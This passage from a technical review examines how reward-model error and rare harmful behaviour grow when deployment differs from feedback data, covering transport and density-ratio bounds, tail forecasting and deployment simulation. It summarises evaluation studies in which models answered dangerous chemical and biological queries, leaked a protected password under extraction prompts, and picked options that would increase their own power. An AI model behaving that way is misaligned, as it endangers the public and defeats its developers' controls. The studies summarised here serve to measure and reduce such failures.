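Gaikwad claims that this proportion is at most τ. When there are no false positives, φ is 0 and the proportion is 1, so the claim fails for any detector that misses some hard contexts. Gaikwad then concludes in the proof that the number of queries must be at least log(γ/η)/(2ατε²), which does not contain φ.

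False positives can matter more than misses. Suppose the detector flags 90% of hard contexts and 5% of common ones. Then only 15% of the flagged contexts are hard, and if the labels on the others are coin flips, they dilute the majority. The learner then needs about 4,900 labels instead of 115, and must draw about 83,000 contexts to get them, compared with the 12,800 given by the paper's formula.

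Building a detector is also difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training a model to predict whether a rare event will occur is itself a rare-event problem. If the event has probability μ, ordinary sampling produces about one example per 1/μ samples.

### How far to trust the result

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* is a working paper, open to revision. It specifies synthetic experiments in detail, including the number of random seeds, but reports no results and has placeholders for the figures. Its predictions about how detectors would help in practice are therefore untested.

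The paper's rule for labels also contains an error. It sets the probability that a label favours the better response at ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the better response also changes between the worlds, so both produce the same labels. The proof needs ½ + ε in both, as assumed above. With this correction, the theorem describes feedback that is noisy but favours the better response more often than not, whereas Gaikwad describes feedback that is systematically biased on hard contexts. If biased labels were the same in both worlds, no amount of data would distinguish the worlds, and the learner would lose at least γ/2 in one of them.

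The paper treats labels on common contexts as coin flips. Real preference data on ordinary requests do carry information, but the proof of the lower limit requires only that these labels have the same distribution in both worlds. The more important assumption is that either preference is possible in hard contexts, whatever people prefer in common ones. This assumption would fail if the true reward were smooth and some hard contexts were close enough to common ones, because labels on the common contexts would then be evidence about the hard ones. Preferences on the two questions about locked phones, for example, are not smooth in this way.

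The paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", overstates its theorem. The limit shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, and in the example the factor is 0.0003 with 10,000 contexts. The argument is most useful for showing that the limit depends on nα, the expected number of hard contexts among those drawn, so a large dataset does not help if nα is small.

### Different prevalence in feedback and deployment

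Gaikwad uses the same distribution for learning and for measuring the loss, and considers a change in prevalence only for an already fixed policy. When there are two responses, the proof extends easily to a learner trained on one distribution and used on another, though the paper does not include this extension.

Let α_S be the prevalence of hard contexts in the feedback data and α_T their prevalence in deployment. The first step of the proof is about losses, which now occur in deployment, so γ becomes α_T Δ. The other steps are about labels, which come from the feedback distribution, so the expected number of labels on hard contexts is at most nα_S. In one of the two worlds, the expected loss in deployment is therefore at least

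(α_T Δ / 4) × exp(−n α_S κ(ε)).

The limit on the loss is proportional to how common a kind of context is in deployment, so if the context becomes 20 times as common there, the limit is 20 times as high. How common the context is in the feedback data appears in the exponent, so if it becomes 20 times as rare there, the developer needs 20 times as many labels to keep the limit where it was.

In the running example, α_S is 0.001 and α_T is 0.02. Suppose the better response to a rare context has a true reward of 0.8 and the worse one 0.05, so Δ is 0.75, and ε is still 0.1. The table also includes a feedback set in which rare contexts are as common as in deployment.

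| Labelled contexts | Rare share of feedback | Expected rare contexts | Least average loss in deployment | Least loss per rare context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
| 33,000 | 0.1% | 33 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 33,000 | 2% | 660 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A thousand labels in which rare contexts are as common as in deployment do nearly as well as a dataset the size of InstructGPT's in which they make up 0.1%. A developer who could find rare contexts and raise their share of the feedback to 10% would do better still, since 1,000 labels would then include about 100 of them. In Bakman and colleagues' experiment, 50 good answers to privacy questions were enough to undo the damage. At a prevalence of 0.1%, collecting 50 such questions by random sampling would take about 50,000 prompts.

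The Wasserstein distance does not reflect this. If the rare kind were absent from S and made up 1.9% of T, W1 would be 0.019, the same as in the running example. But with 33,000 labels, the lowest average loss would be about 14 times as high, because none of the labels would be for the rare kind.

### The average over the worst cases

Instead of averaging the error over all contexts, a developer can average it over the worst 2%. This is a worst-share average, known in finance as conditional value at risk or CVaR. In the running example, the rare kind makes up only 0.1% of S, so the worst 2% consists of those contexts plus 1.9% from the common kind, and the average is

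(0.001 × 0.9 + 0.019 × 0.1) / 0.02 = 0.14.

On T, the rare kind fills the whole 2% and the average is 0.90. The overall average error rises by only 0.0152.

A small Wasserstein distance limits this rise much less tightly than it limits the rise in the overall average. Let ρ be the worst share, here 0.02. Then

|worst-share average on T − worst-share average on S| ≤ L × W1(S, T) / ρ.

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove the inequality for distributions of losses. Their proof starts from another way of writing the worst-share average of a loss f:

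smallest value, over all thresholds z, of z + (average of max(f − z, 0)) / ρ.

For any fixed threshold z, max(f − z, 0) changes by no more than f does. By the basic bound, its averages under two distributions of losses therefore differ by at most the W1 between those distributions. Dividing the averages by ρ makes the bound W1/ρ. If two functions of z never differ by more than some amount, their minimums don't either, which completes the proof. The bound extends to contexts through the plan that moves S to T with the smallest average distance. Moving a context by a distance d changes its loss by at most L × d, so the W1 between the two distributions of losses is at most L × W1(S, T).

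The running example has L = 0.8 and W1 = 0.019.

| Worst share | Average on S | Average on T | Change | Bound on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1008 | 0.116 | 0.0152 | 0.0152 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.26 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 15.2 |

The bound is exact down to a worst share of 2%, which is the prevalence of the rare kind in T. Below 1.52% it exceeds 1 and is vacuous. To guarantee that the worst-2% average would rise by no more than 0.05, a developer would need W1 to be at most 0.00125, which would allow the rare kind to grow from 0.1% to 0.225% of contexts.

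Sampling also affects worst-share averages. In a test set of 1,000 contexts from S, the worst 2% is 20 contexts. Their measured average is 0.10 if none of them is rare, which happens 37% of the time, and 0.14 if one is. It could reach the deployment figure of 0.90 only if the test set contained 20 rare contexts, and the expected number is one.

### Limiting the longest move

W1 averages the distance moved over all the probability, so it can stay small even when a little probability moves a long way. For p > 1, Wp gives long moves more weight by raising each distance to the power p before averaging, then taking the p-th root of the average. As p grows, Wp approaches W∞, the smallest distance d for which some transport plan moves no probability farther than d.

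*Wasserstein sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation* (2020) gives the constants for worst-share averages. For Wp, the factor 1/ρ becomes (1/ρ)^(1/p), so a worst share of 2% gives a factor of 50 for W1, 7.1 for W2 and 1 for W∞. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for a wider family of risk measures that includes the worst-share average. A review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), uses such constants to bound the worst value a risk measure can take over all distributions within a given Wp distance of the observed one.

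The result for W∞ holds because, if no context moves further than W∞, no error rises by more than L × W∞. The average over any worst share then can't rise by more than that, and neither can the largest error. For points on a line, *Robust risk measures* (2026) expresses Wp in terms of the differences between the quantiles of the two distributions, and W∞ is the largest such difference.

The W∞ bound helps when every context changes slightly. Suppose users rephrase all their requests and each request moves a distance of 0.05. W1 and W∞ are then at most 0.05, and with L at 0.8 the overall average error can change by at most 0.04. For the worst 2% of cases, the W1 bound gives a limit of 2, which is vacuous, while the W∞ bound still gives 0.04.

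W∞ is of little use when the prevalence of a rare kind of context changes. In the running example W∞ is 1, because some of the probability has to move from one kind to the other, and it would still be 1 if only one context in a billion moved. W1 bounds the change in the worst-2% average at 0.76, W2 at 0.78 and W∞ at 0.80, so the stricter distances give slightly weaker bounds here. A developer also cannot confirm from samples alone that W∞ is small, because a kind of context too rare to appear in the samples could be any distance away.

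A small W1 does not guarantee similar scores in the very worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum compare two distributions by the score that one input in n exceeds under each. They prove that these two scores can be arbitrarily far apart once n is large enough, however small the W1 and the KL divergence between the distributions are.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer can also try to predict the worst cases rather than bound them. Because a model's responses are random, a query that produced a safe answer in a test might produce a harmful one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. This is informative even when no failure has occurred, because a query with a p of 0.01 is more likely to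 fail than one with a p of 0.000001.

The method measures p for each of m test queries and converts it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line, so the method fits a line to them and extends it to rarer queries.

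Suppose one test query in 100 scores above −2, a p of 0.0006, and one in 1,000 scores above −1, a p of 0.07. The line rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, so it predicts that one query in 10,000 will score above 0, a p of 0.37, and one in 100,000 above 1, a p of 0.69. A developer who saw few or no failures in 1,000 test queries would therefore expect some queries in deployment to fail more often than not.

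Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now several generations old. To keep costs down, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword.

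| Forecast, for misuse queries | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Probability of at least one harmful output (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Errors are measured in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7, so the rest must have been much further off. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

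The method also did well with misaligned actions, such as choosing an option that would increase the model's power. Here the inputs were system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model to set up a product. The average error in estimating the highest probability of a misaligned choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were multiple-choice, and that a model's answers to them may not reflect its behaviour in open-ended use.

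The third forecast is the probability of at least one harmful output, which can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues explicitly state. They study the effect of increasing the number of queries without changing the distribution, and they note that adversaries may adapt and that users may take a model into new settings. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases.

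### Forecasts when a kind of context is missing

Even when the two distributions are the same, a small test set may by chance contain none of the contexts that matter most. Schwarzer and Niekum analyse this case by splitting the forecast's error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kind.

The noise comes from chance variation in the top test scores, and it tends to make forecasts too high for a line through ten scores. Curvature appears when the scores don't follow a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The last term appears when deployment contains a rare high-risk kind of input that the test set lacks, and it can only make the forecast too low.

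In the example above, suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a rare kind with an elicitation probability of 0.9. A test set of 1,000 queries will contain no queries of this kind 90% of the time. The line fitted to the other queries reaches 0.9 only at about one query in 1.8 million, so the forecast understates the frequency of these rare queries by a factor of about 180.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts were too low on real prompts, for all eleven models they tested (270 million to 32 billion parameters). They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The test covers one narrow behaviour and one dataset, but the researchers did not construct it to make the forecast fail.

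One approach changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It repeatedly splits a set of inputs into a small test part and a large deployment part, then fine-tunes the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test part to the deployment part. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and the rare inputs were prompts optimised to extract the password. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely.

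The method can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In an early version without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore uses a score's training signal only where following it would lower the score. Another version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

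In one experiment with a distribution shift, the test prompts came only from the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. This shift raised the squared error of the untrained model's forecast from 3.08 to 13.83. Fine-tuning with the same mismatch improved the forecast by about as much as fine-tuning without it. But this fine-tuning requires samples from the deployment distribution, so it helps only with shifts the developer already knows about. The largest model trained in the experiments had 8 billion parameters.

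### Uncertainty about the tail

The straight line in these forecasts assumes that the probability of high scores falls off exponentially. Statisticians describe how quickly extreme values become rare with a number called the tail index. It is 0 for an exponential tail, positive if extreme values are more common than that, and negative if there is a hard upper limit.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Luca Zhou, 2026) shows that estimates of the tail index can be very unreliable. The study measured the toxicity of four models' completions and fitted the tail to the worst 5% of scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. The pilot had nevertheless passed a standard test of fit.

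Even the larger figures were misleading, because the toxicity scores were probabilities and could not exceed 1, which distorted the fit. After a transformation removed this limit, the tail indices of all four models were close to 0, so their tails were light. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models takes at least 1,570 scores in the tail of each, or about 31,400 prompts.

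If the true tail index were 0, an estimate of it from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.32 by the formula Zhou uses. Ten scores are therefore too few to check whether a straight line is the right shape for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The tests on up to 90,000 queries provide evidence that it often is, but only for the kinds of query tested.

Several groups have tried to measure small probabilities directly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but use its internal representations to regularly shift the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model towards harmful outputs and combines this with classical rare-event methods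 to estimate how likely such outputs are for a given context. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples in the space of the model's internal activations, and suggests that its estimates could make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more precise.

These methods can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but each estimate applies to a particular context or distribution of contexts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports probabilities under a stated reference distribution of prompts. An estimate that a failure occurs once in a million prompts could be accurate for that distribution but far too low for users whose prompts are different.

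### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make test contexts resemble deployment is to take them from deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most safety evaluations are of little use for estimating how often a behaviour will occur in deployment, because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative and are recognisable as tests. Before releasing a new model, their team at OpenAI instead has it respond to recent user conversations and counts the undesired responses.

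According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, OpenAI tested deployment simulation on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from the released model. The post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time.

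The simulation's estimates of the rates were less decisive. Among behaviours with changes of that size, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation had a lower error than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. It did better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases where they could compare the two. Both samples are small, and OpenAI was evaluating its own method.

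Replaying conversations reduces prompt shift but doesn't remove it, since the recorded users were talking to an earlier model and may use the new one differently. Replay also has the sampling problem described at the start of this section. As *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* points out, the simulation becomes imprecise when events are rare enough. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations would occur an average of 0.13 times in 1.3 million.

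Outside researchers generally can't use the method on the same data because user conversations are private. OpenAI has therefore examined whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. For rare contexts, the public conversations would have to match deployment in the part of the distribution where both datasets have the fewest examples.

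## Density-ratio bounds compared with transport bounds

Developers without labelled conversations from deployment can still make their feedback data resemble deployment by giving more weight to contexts that are more common there than in the data. The right weight is the density ratio, w = T(x)/S(x). In the running example, the weight is 0.02/0.001 = 20 for the rare kind of context and 0.98/0.999 = 0.981 for the common kind.

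With these weights, the average of any error f over S equals its plain average over T:

E_S[w f] = Σ S(x) × (T(x)/S(x)) × f(x) = E_T f.

In the example, 0.999 × 0.981 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 20 × 0.9 = 0.116, the true error in deployment. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It is exact on average but noisy when a few contexts have large weights. With 1,000 labelled contexts from S, the estimate is about 0.098 if none of them is rare, 0.116 if one is and 0.152 if three are. Its standard error is 0.018, which is larger than the error gap of 0.0152 it is meant to detect. With 1,000 labelled contexts from T, the standard error would be 0.0035.

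### A bound from the density ratio

Tang and colleagues use the same weights to derive a bound. Let e(x, y) = r(x, y) − R(x, y) be the reward model's signed error. The χ² divergence of T from S is the average of (w − 1)² over S, so it is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows quickly when some inputs are much more common in T. The bound is

|E_T e| ≤ √(1 + χ²(T‖S)) × √(E_S[e²]).

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the feedback distribution. The first, called the coverage coefficient, limits how much that error can grow in deployment.

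1. Importance weighting gives E_T e = E_S[w e].
2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, so |E_S[w e]| ≤ √(E_S[w²]) × √(E_S[e²]).
3. Since w averages 1 over S, the average of (w − 1)² is E_S[w²] − 2 + 1. Therefore E_S[w²] = 1 + χ²(T‖S).

In the running example, E_S[w²] is 0.999 × 0.981² + 0.001 × 20² = 1.361, and the coefficient is its square root, 1.167. The mean squared error on S is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0108, and its square root is 0.104. The bound is 1.167 × 0.104 = 0.121, and the true error on T is 0.116.

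This is a limit on the whole error in deployment, whereas the basic transport bound limits the change in error. For a fair comparison we can bound the change with density ratios too. Because w − 1 averages 0 over S, subtracting the mean error from f makes no difference to E_S[(w − 1) f], and Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

|E_T f − E_S f| ≤ √χ²(T‖S) × (standard deviation of f on S).

In the running example, the density-ratio bound is 0.601 × 0.0253 = 0.0152, which equals the true gap. Both this bound and the transport bound are exact here only because there are two kinds of context. In the earlier example with short, medium and long conversations, the true gap is 0.04, while the density-ratio bound is 0.14 and the transport bound is 0.28.

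With 1,000 test prompts, one response to each and no KL penalty, the sampling term in Tang and colleagues' full theorem adds 0.094 at 95% confidence. More test prompts would shrink this term but leave the 0.121 unchanged. Developers can reduce the 0.121 only with a more accurate reward model or preference data closer to what the policy will be given in deployment.

### Separating prompts from policies

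An input's density ratio is the ratio for its context multiplied by the ratio for the response in that context. Tang and colleagues use this to split the coefficient:

coefficient ≤ C_prompt × C_policy.

C_prompt is the root-mean-square of p_T(x)/p_S(x) over feedback contexts. C_policy is the root-mean-square ratio of the two policies' response probabilities, in the context where it is largest. The proof first averages the square of this second ratio over responses in each context, then replaces every context's average with the largest one.

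Suppose the policy that generated the feedback responses chose evenly between two responses in every context, and further training raised the probability of one of them to 90%. C_policy is then √(0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 1.28, and the coefficient is 1.167 × 1.28 = 1.49. If the policy had changed only on the rare kind of context, the actual coefficient would be 1.27, but the product would still be 1.49. A large change in a few contexts can therefore make the split much looser than the original bound.

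The policy factor also grows with the length of the response. If the old policy chose each token 50:50 between two options and the new one chooses 55:45, the mean squared ratio is only 1.01 per token. Over 500 tokens it grows to 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so C_policy is about 12. Even with no change in prompts, the bound is then 12 × 0.104 = 1.25, which is vacuous for errors between 0 and 1.

The KL penalty used in RLHF does not prevent this, because it limits the average logarithm of the ratio, which depends much less on extreme ratios than the average square does. If RLHF raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the coefficient is 10.

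### When the feedback lacks a kind of context

We can make the rare kind rarer in the feedback while keeping it at 2% of deployment. The true error on T stays at 0.116.

| Rare share of S | Coefficient | Root-mean-square error on S | Density-ratio bound on T error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| 0.1% | 1.17 | 0.104 | 0.121 |
| 0.01% | 2.23 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 0.001% | 6.40 | 0.100 | 0.640 |
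| 0 | infinite | 0.100 | none |

The bound is looser with no shift than with a rare share of 0.1%. Cauchy-Schwarz is exact when the error is proportional to the density ratio. With no shift, the ratio is 1 everywhere but the error still varies, so the root-mean-square error exceeds the mean error.

Tang and colleagues exclude the last row by assuming that T has zero probability wherever S does. The transport bound is 0.116 in every row if the Lipschitz constant L is 0.8, but in the last row that value has to be assumed. All the labelled contexts there have an error of 0.1, which is as consistent with an L of 0.1 as with an L of 0.8. With an L of 0.1, the bound would be 0.102, which is below the true error.

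A cruder argument gives nearly as good a bound here without assuming smoothness. If no error can exceed 1, the average error in deployment is at most 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.118, where the second term covers the unseen 2%. More generally, a developer can apply the density-ratio bound to the part of T that S covers and add the probability of the rest. To do this, the developer needs to estimate how much of deployment is new, which could be done from unlabelled usage logs. The bound becomes useless when most of deployment is new, which is when a trustworthy Lipschitz constant would help most.

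### What each approach assumes

The density-ratio bound does not require smooth errors or a distance between contexts. For example, the questions about one's own locked phone and someone else's are 0.01 apart, but the reward model's errors on them might be 0.1 and 0.9. If the second question makes up 0.1% of S and 2% of T, the density-ratio bound on the error on T is still 0.121. A developer who used the transport bound with an assumed L of 0.8 would conclude that the error could rise by at most 0.00015, which is about a hundredth of the true rise.

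The density-ratio bound requires overlap between S and T, and text has very little. Almost every prompt is a new string of words, so the ratio for exact wordings is usually infinite or impossible to estimate. The running example has a ratio of 20 only because we grouped contexts into two kinds. Grouping brings back a form of smoothness, because it assumes that the average error within a kind is the same in S and T. If the overdose questions in the feedback were mostly about household medicines and those in deployment mostly about street drugs, the ratio for the group would not show this difference.

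Like the transport bound, the density-ratio bound doesn't account for a change in preferences unless the distributions include preferences. For errors defined by comparisons, the ratio must also be computed over pairs of responses. In the earlier example with four answers, no pair occurs in both S and T, so the ratio is infinite.

Density ratios are therefore better when deployment contains the same kinds of context as the feedback in different proportions, and the feedback includes a fair number of each. The transport bound is better when users express familiar requests in new words. In the earlier example of rephrased requests, the feedback and deployment contexts may not overlap at all, but the transport bound still limits the rise in average error to 0.04. When a kind of context is absent from the feedback and far from everything in it, neither bound can replace collecting labels.

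### Average utility when users disagree

Related work measures how much users lose when RLHF fits one reward model to people who want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 1 means that training achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of it.

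The model has a single context, so it contains no prompt shift. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(b(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). A larger b means more consistent choices. The comparisons come from a distribution μ over responses, and their number goes to infinity. The final policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy π₀.

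Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons reveal little about how much people care. Suppose b is 5 and 70% of users have a utility of 0.3 for response A and 0 for response B, while the other 30% have a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B. A wins 57% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher. But A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.30, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.43. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about b/2 in some cases, or 2.5 when b is 5.

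RLHF can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with b. An alternative method looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in comparisons, and its distortion stays at about b/2.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, 2026) trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between μ and π₀. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards under several strengths of KL regularisation. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to b × B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between μ and π₀. When μ and π₀ are the same, the distortion is at most proportional to b, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

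The distortion result depends much less strongly on the density ratio than Tang and colleagues' bound does. Squaring the ratio from 20 to 400 only doubles B, because the logarithm rises from 3.0 to 6.0. However, the distortion result compares the preference data with the model before reinforcement learning, rather than with the deployed policy, and it measures lost utility rather than reward-model error. Developers can largely control this mismatch by asking labellers to compare responses from the reference policy. The result still requires overlap, since B is infinite if one distribution can produce a response that the other can't.

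### Reweighting for new responses

For responses, developers can calculate density ratios exactly. A language model gives a probability to every possible response, and that probability is never zero, so overlap is guaranteed in principle. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this to correct a reward model as the policy changes. They weight each comparison by

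w = (π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x)) / (π₀(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ wrote the original responses. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the human choice are the same above and below the line, so both cancel. The method therefore corrects for response shift but not for prompt shift or preference shift.

Their argument for the weights is that a reward model of limited size can't match human preferences everywhere. Ordinary training finds the best fit for responses from π₀, which may not be the best fit for responses from π even with unlimited data. With exact weights, the fit converges to the best one for π as data accumulate. But their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight. If two responses are each 20 times as likely under π as under π₀, the comparison between them has a weight of 20 × 20 = 400.

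In the experiments, a large reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored the results in place of human judges. The researchers trained a policy, reweighted the original comparisons, and retrained the policy's reward model on them. They then continued training the policy, penalising distance from its most recent version instead of from π₀. The table shows how often the large reward model preferred a policy's output to a reference response. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

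| Task and model | Uncorrected reward model | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the weights may have contributed little to them. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the KL penalty's reference point raised this to 67.5%. One corrected reward model brought it to 68.6%, and two brought it to 71.7%. This comparison used a single random seed, and the method's results varied by two or three points in experiments that used three seeds.

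The weights also differed greatly from those in the theory. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. No comparison could have a weight above 1.0023, and one that had become 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely still had a weight of 0.79. A reward model trained with weights this close to equal should differ only slightly from an unweighted one, and the proof of convergence doesn't cover it. The method also beat PPO with larger exponents, up to 0.03, but the results showed no clear trend. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, where three rounds were enough to reach a nearly optimal policy.

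Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, apply the same weights to DPO. They show that DPO's implicit KL penalty works properly only while the policy is close to π₀. Beyond that, training can raise the probability of responses that nobody has judged. Their remedy multiplies each comparison's loss by w, with an upper limit to control the noise. (The printed formula takes the larger of w and the limit, but the description makes clear that they intend the smaller.)

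They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. In summarization with a weak KL penalty, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse, while the weighted version did not decline. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the weighted version won 6.33% of comparisons and DPO won 5.81%. A method that adds a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty did better than both on AlpacaEval, at 6.85%, but worse than DPO on the conversations, at 67.2%.

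Nguyen and colleagues report that the average ratio π/π₀ on the training responses fell during training, so each comparison counted for less and training gradually stopped by itself. They regard this as a useful form of early stopping, and the results support them. But it also means that the weights had stopped correcting for the shift from π₀ to π. The true average of π/π₀ over fresh responses from π₀ is always 1, so a falling average on the training data means that the policy has moved probability to responses the dataset doesn't contain. Reweighting the existing comparisons can't show what people would think of those responses.

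## Estimating the distance and the Lipschitz constant for text

A transport bound requires values for W1 and L. The running example supplied both, but for real text developers have to estimate them from samples. If either estimate is too low, the computed L × W1 can be smaller than the true gap.

### Turning text into points

The usual way to define a distance between texts is to convert each text into a vector of several hundred numbers with an embedding model and take the Euclidean distance between the vectors. This distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can be 0 for two different texts.

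Many tools instead report the cosine of the angle between two vectors, but 1 minus the cosine is unsuitable as a distance for two reasons. First, it violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 0.29 for each 45-degree step but 1 between the first and last vectors, which is more than the two steps combined. Zhu and colleagues accordingly reserve the name Wasserstein for costs built from a true distance. Second, it can rule out a finite L. At a small angle θ, 1 minus the cosine is about θ²/2, so if the error changes in proportion to θ, the ratio of the change in error to 1 minus the cosine has no upper limit. Scaling every vector to length 1 and using the straight-line distance avoids both problems.

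Two texts with similar vectors but opposite preferred answers pose a harder problem. Suppose an embedding puts the two questions about locked phones 0.05 apart, and the reward model's errors on them are 0.1 and 0.9. L must then be at least 0.8/0.05 = 16, so the bound is vacuous for any W1 above 0.0625.

Embeddings also seem to miss much of what determines a reward model's score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried to predict the average score each of six reward models gave to a prompt's responses. A linear method using the prompt's embedding explained only 7–31% of the variation on held-out prompts. The dataset had only about 500 prompts, which may partly explain this, since the same method explained 38–53% on the prompts used for fitting. Either way, two prompts with similar embeddings could easily receive quite different scores.

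Another option is to measure the distance between the reward model's own final vectors for each context and response. Many reward models calculate their score as a weighted sum of the numbers in this vector, so the score's Lipschitz constant is exactly the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. This doesn't bound the constant for the true reward, which depends on people's preferences. If the reward model gives nearly the same vector to two cases that people judge differently, the true reward has a very large Lipschitz constant under this distance.

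### Three estimators

The most direct estimate of W1 uses equal-sized samples from S and T. A developer calculates the distance between every context in one sample and every context in the other. The estimate is the lowest average distance over all one-to-one matchings between the two samples.

The estimate from matching the two samples is, on average, at least W1. Some function with Lipschitz constant 1 has averages under S and T that differ by W1. The expected difference between its averages on the two samples is also W1, and the smallest average distance between matched points can't be less than the difference on those samples. A particular pair of samples can still give an estimate below W1.

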